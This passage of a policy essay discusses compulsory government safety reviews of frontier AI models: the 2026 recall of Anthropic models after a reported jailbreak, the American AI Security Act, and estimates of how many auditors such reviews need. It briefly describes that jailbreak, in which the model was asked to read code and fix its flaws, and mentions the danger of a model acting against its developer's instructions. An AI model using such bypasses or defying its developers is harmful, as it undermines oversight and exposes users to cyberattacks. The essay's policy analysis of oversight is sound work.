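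Accounts of the danger also differ. Mills writes that the bypass could have exposed the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, so its account needs independent confirmation.

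On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the order was not based on any systematic evaluation. Another company had found the jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, and Sexton asks whether officials would have treated it the same way, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military work. He offers no proof of political motives, but outsiders could not rule them out because the department did not explain why it lifted the restrictions or what had made the models safe.

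The government had run tests and had the power to act, but it had no public procedure connecting the two. With such a procedure, Anthropic could have known what kind of jailbreak justifies a recall, who must confirm it, and how the company can respond. The government might still need to issue an emergency order before anyone has finished an investigation, but the order should expire after a few days unless the testers confirm the danger in writing.

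### The American AI Security Act

On 18 September 2026, Gottheimer announced a bill to make reviews compulsory. He introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the Commerce Department write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, describes the main steps.

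Before Calder releases Larch, it gives the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes this as "full access". The NSA then has 30 days to find out whether Larch could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can extend the review once, by 30 days.

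Suppose the NSA finds that Larch is too helpful to hackers and recommends stronger filters. Calder generally has to carry out the recommendations before it can deploy Larch. Larch needs another review if Calder later modifies it substantially. If the government doesn't finish its review on time, Calder may deploy the model.

This last rule treats a missed deadline as approval, a risk that also arose with the proposed FINRA-style body. The NSA would be most likely to miss the deadline on a new and unfamiliar model that needs more tests, the kind that should worry it most. Congress could limit the rule to models that score no higher on the NSA's classified tests than a model the agency has already cleared.

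The bill's review would also miss some of what went wrong in 2026. The listed dangers are mostly about people misusing a model. Testers need different methods to look for the separate danger that Larch might act against its developer's instructions. A review before deployment also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and can judge a cyberattack tool better than almost anyone, but testing models could conflict with its other work. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws could help it do that. Developers and foreign customers may wonder whether it would want those flaws fixed. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would instead have given the job to a new AI Safety Review Office in the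 Commerce Department, which could still have asked the NSA for help with the classified parts.

Requiring permission to publish a model's weights might also face a free speech challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for publishing encryption code violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question remains unsettled. A hosted service would probably be easier to regulate, because the rules would restrict what a company provides to customers more than what it publishes.

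### Anthropic's position and Third Way's two routes

Anthropic has called for government testing modelled on the FAA's. On the day it switched off Fable 5, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gottheimer's bill would provide the statute and a timetable, but the process would be hard to make transparent because the NSA's tests and much of its evidence would be secret.

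An FAA-style system for AI would lack aviation's settled design rules, so an NSA reviewer would have to decide how much a model could help hackers and still be approved. If the developer, Calder, also ran the tests and submitted the evidence, as aircraft manufacturers do, the government would depend on Calder's choice of tests.

Under one of the two review options in Third Way's proposal, CAISI would decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Sexton likes the simplicity of this option and thinks CAISI could use classified information fairly easily. But he worries that the review would be too slow, since a developer may release models every few months while an agency can take years. He also worries that a White House could use control over releases for purposes unrelated to safety.

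The alternative is for licensed private auditors, called IVOs in the FRONTIER Act, to check developers. They might work faster than a government agency and be harder for a president to pressure. But they would depend on fees from the companies they audit and would have more difficulty getting classified information.

Sexton points out that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide whether a new model should be released to the public. The Commerce Secretary can restrict a model in an emergency, but otherwise it goes on sale. He also objects that leaving this power with the Secretary exposes it to politics. Giving it to an IVO instead would face the constitutional limits on private regulators.

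The two routes could be combined, with IVOs examining a company's practices at length and CAISI running the secret tests and deciding on release. Sexton treats them as alternatives, but says either one needs a properly funded CAISI. He also proposes releasing models in stages, starting with people who defend critical infrastructure, and making every decision to block a model temporary and reversible where possible.

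### What public reviewers can do

The best reason to involve the government is that some tests require classified knowledge. A private tester may be able to tell that Larch has described a nuclear device without knowing whether the description would work, and the people who know can't legally tell her. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, which Anthropic would have struggled to tell apart alone. Gottheimer similarly argues that outside testers lack both the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews.

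The government can also compel developers to take part if a statute allows it. This matters most for developers that are still unknown, or that have just fallen far behind their rivals and want to skip a month of tests.

Public officials are accountable too, since legislators can question them and courts can often review their decisions. But this accountability is weaker than it sounds. In the Fable 5 case, the letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, and the 2018 act left little room for appeal. If officials may keep the evidence secret from the public, they should at least have to show it to a judge and to members of the developer's staff who have security clearance.

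### What can go wrong

Compulsory reviews would delay releases, though perhaps by less than developers fear. Some outside evaluators already get 20 business days (28 calendar days) to test a model before launch, so a 30-day government review run at the same time would add two days. A review lasting the full 60 days would add about a month, during which companies that want to use Larch to find their own security flaws would also have to wait. Repeated reviews of modified versions could add much more.

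A president might use the approval process to punish a company he dislikes, or push an agency to approve a national champion's model before an election. Written criteria make this kind of political pressure harder to hide. If the rules fail any model that completes a certain simulated attack, officials who make an exception have to explain it.

Officials may also lack the skill to judge the models they review. The ordinary federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, about a fifth of what Thomas estimates a good AI engineer earns. Low pay does not always prevent hiring, since UK AISI has recruited well-known researchers from the industry, but a regulator that reviews every frontier model would need many more such researchers.

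Finally, a government's approval could make people trust a model too much. Suppose 10% of new models have a dangerous flaw and a 30-day review catches 60% of those flaws. Assume for simplicity that the review never rejects a sound model. Among the models that pass, the share with a dangerous flaw is:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40) = 0.04 / 0.94 ≈ 4.3%

The review has cut the risk by more than half, but a hospital that treats approval as proof of safety and stops watching its own network could end up worse off. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak. An approval should include the same warning and state what the testers tried and how long they had.

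### Scaling auditors with revenue

Stein and colleagues based their estimate of hundreds of public auditing staff partly on staffing at other regulators. For each regulator, they divided the number of staff who do audit work by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then multiplied the result by $25 billion, the size of the US generative AI industry in 2024.

For aviation, they began with two FAA divisions. They assumed that a third of the 5,140 people in Flight Standards worked on certification, inspection, surveillance, investigation and enforcement. They removed a fifth of these for enforcement, which left about 1,370. Another 452 came from Aircraft Certification, for a total of 1,822. The revenue figure was $63 billion, so the result for AI was:

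1,822 / 63 × 25 ≈ 723 people

The table shows the same calculation for four regimes, with an added column for an AI industry with revenue of $100 billion. That figure is an assumption, but probably a conservative one after two years of very fast growth. The revenue for nuclear cybersecurity is calculated from the published ratio.

| Regime | Audit staff | Revenue | Staff per $1bn | AI at $25bn | AI at $100bn |
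|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.54bn | 66.7 | 1,667 | 6,667 |
| Civil aircraft | 1,822 | $63bn | 28.9 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185bn | 6.5 | 163 | 654 |
| Financial securities | 30 | $161bn | 0.19 | 5 | 19 |

Even in 2024, the method gave between 5 and 1,667 auditors, depending on which industry AI is compared to. At $100 billion, the nuclear comparison gives 6,667 auditors, more than twice the entire staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Divided among six frontier developers, that would be about 1,100 government auditors each.

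Revenue is the wrong basis for estimating how many auditors are needed, because auditors' work depends on the models they test. If Calder sells Larch to four times as many customers, its revenue roughly quadruples, but the NSA still has only one model to examine. If a price war then halves Calder's revenue, the number of auditors under the formula would also halve, even though the model would be just as dangerous. A model that Calder uses only internally earns nothing directly, so it would get no auditors. Stein and colleagues admit that the industry's size doesn't necessarily track the demand for audits, and they call their estimate simplistic.

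The revenue figures also measure different things. For nuclear plants, the study used cybersecurity spending rather than electricity sales. With electricity sales of, say, $30 billion, the same 36 people would imply 30 AI auditors instead of 1,667. The FAA count includes staff who inspect airlines, but the revenue is for commercial aircraft.

### Counting the work for each model

The same study has a more useful estimate in its appendix, which starts from the work needed for one new model or major update. For a future in which AI risks are high, it allows 10 to 100 people for a month for each of four tasks:

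- specialists in weapons and other dangers question the model at length;
- engineers build software around the model to draw out its full abilities;
- researchers study how people behave when they use it;
- other researchers study its wider effects on society.

Together, the four tasks take between 40 and 400 person-months for each model. If six developers each release two major models a year, a public body would need between 40 and 400 full-time staff for these tasks alone. This is still a guess with a tenfold range, but the estimate properly rises when there is more to test, and it seems reasonable to plan for hundreds of staff.

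The NSA's review under Gottheimer's bill would mostly involve the first two tasks, so it would need 20 to 200 people per model to finish in 30 days. With the extension, it would need half as many, or 10 to 100. Developers often release models within weeks of one another to keep up with competitors. If three models arrived together, the NSA would need three times as many people at once, or it would miss a deadline and let a model through.

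CAISI could not do this on its present budget of $15 million a year, a figure from Sexton's memo. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, that budget would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing power. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, which would pay for about 330 people on the same assumption. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would also authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, but Congress would still have to provide the money.

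UK AISI is better funded. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, although many of them did research that wasn't tied to a particular model release. The EU's AI Office had around 125 employees that year, but only some of them worked on the safety of general-purpose models. The office also wrote guidance, supported European AI companies and coordinated national authorities. Both bodies could run serious tests of a few models at a time, but neither had the hundreds of auditors that the 2024 study recommends for a large jurisdiction.

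| Body | Resources | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $15 million a year | No |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | No |
| EU AI Office | About 125 staff in 2025, across many tasks | The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but doesn't approve it in advance |

The kind of staff matters as much as the number. Stein and colleagues cite law professor Rory Van Loo's count of inspectors and lawyers at US agencies. Inspectors make up 98% of the two groups combined at the FDA but only 3% at the Federal Trade Commission, which mostly brings legal cases. A legislature that gave AI reviews to an agency staffed mostly by lawyers would have to build a laboratory from scratch. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's audit teams, and an AI reviewer would probably need a similar share.

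Agencies also need to cope with sudden increases in work. Stein and colleagues suggest signing agreements in advance with a pool of accredited outside experts, so that officials can call on them within days. They propose funding the system with both public money and industry fees.

### What agencies already buy

Governments have been buying parts of this work since they started testing frontier models. In 2023 the UK taskforce that became AISI brought in outside organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, biological risks and the behaviour of AI agents. The civil service did not have this expertise and could not hire it quickly.

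The EU's AI Office has gone further in dividing the work into contracts. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help supervising general-purpose models. Separate contracts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks. Another covered software for testing AI agents. Contractors can model how a disaster might happen and design and run tests, but the Commission must still judge the results and choose any penalty. That fits the Meroni doctrine, as long as officials understand the tests well enough to disagree with the contractor.

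In the United States, CAISI's predecessor chose Scale AI in February 2025 as its first approved outside evaluator, and the two planned to develop tests together. Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI developers. Four months later, Meta, which trains its own frontier models, bought 49% of the company. An agency that hires evaluators therefore needs a contract that requires them to report any change of ownership and allows the agency to cancel immediately. It also needs its own copy of the tests and data, or it could lose a year's work when the contract ends.
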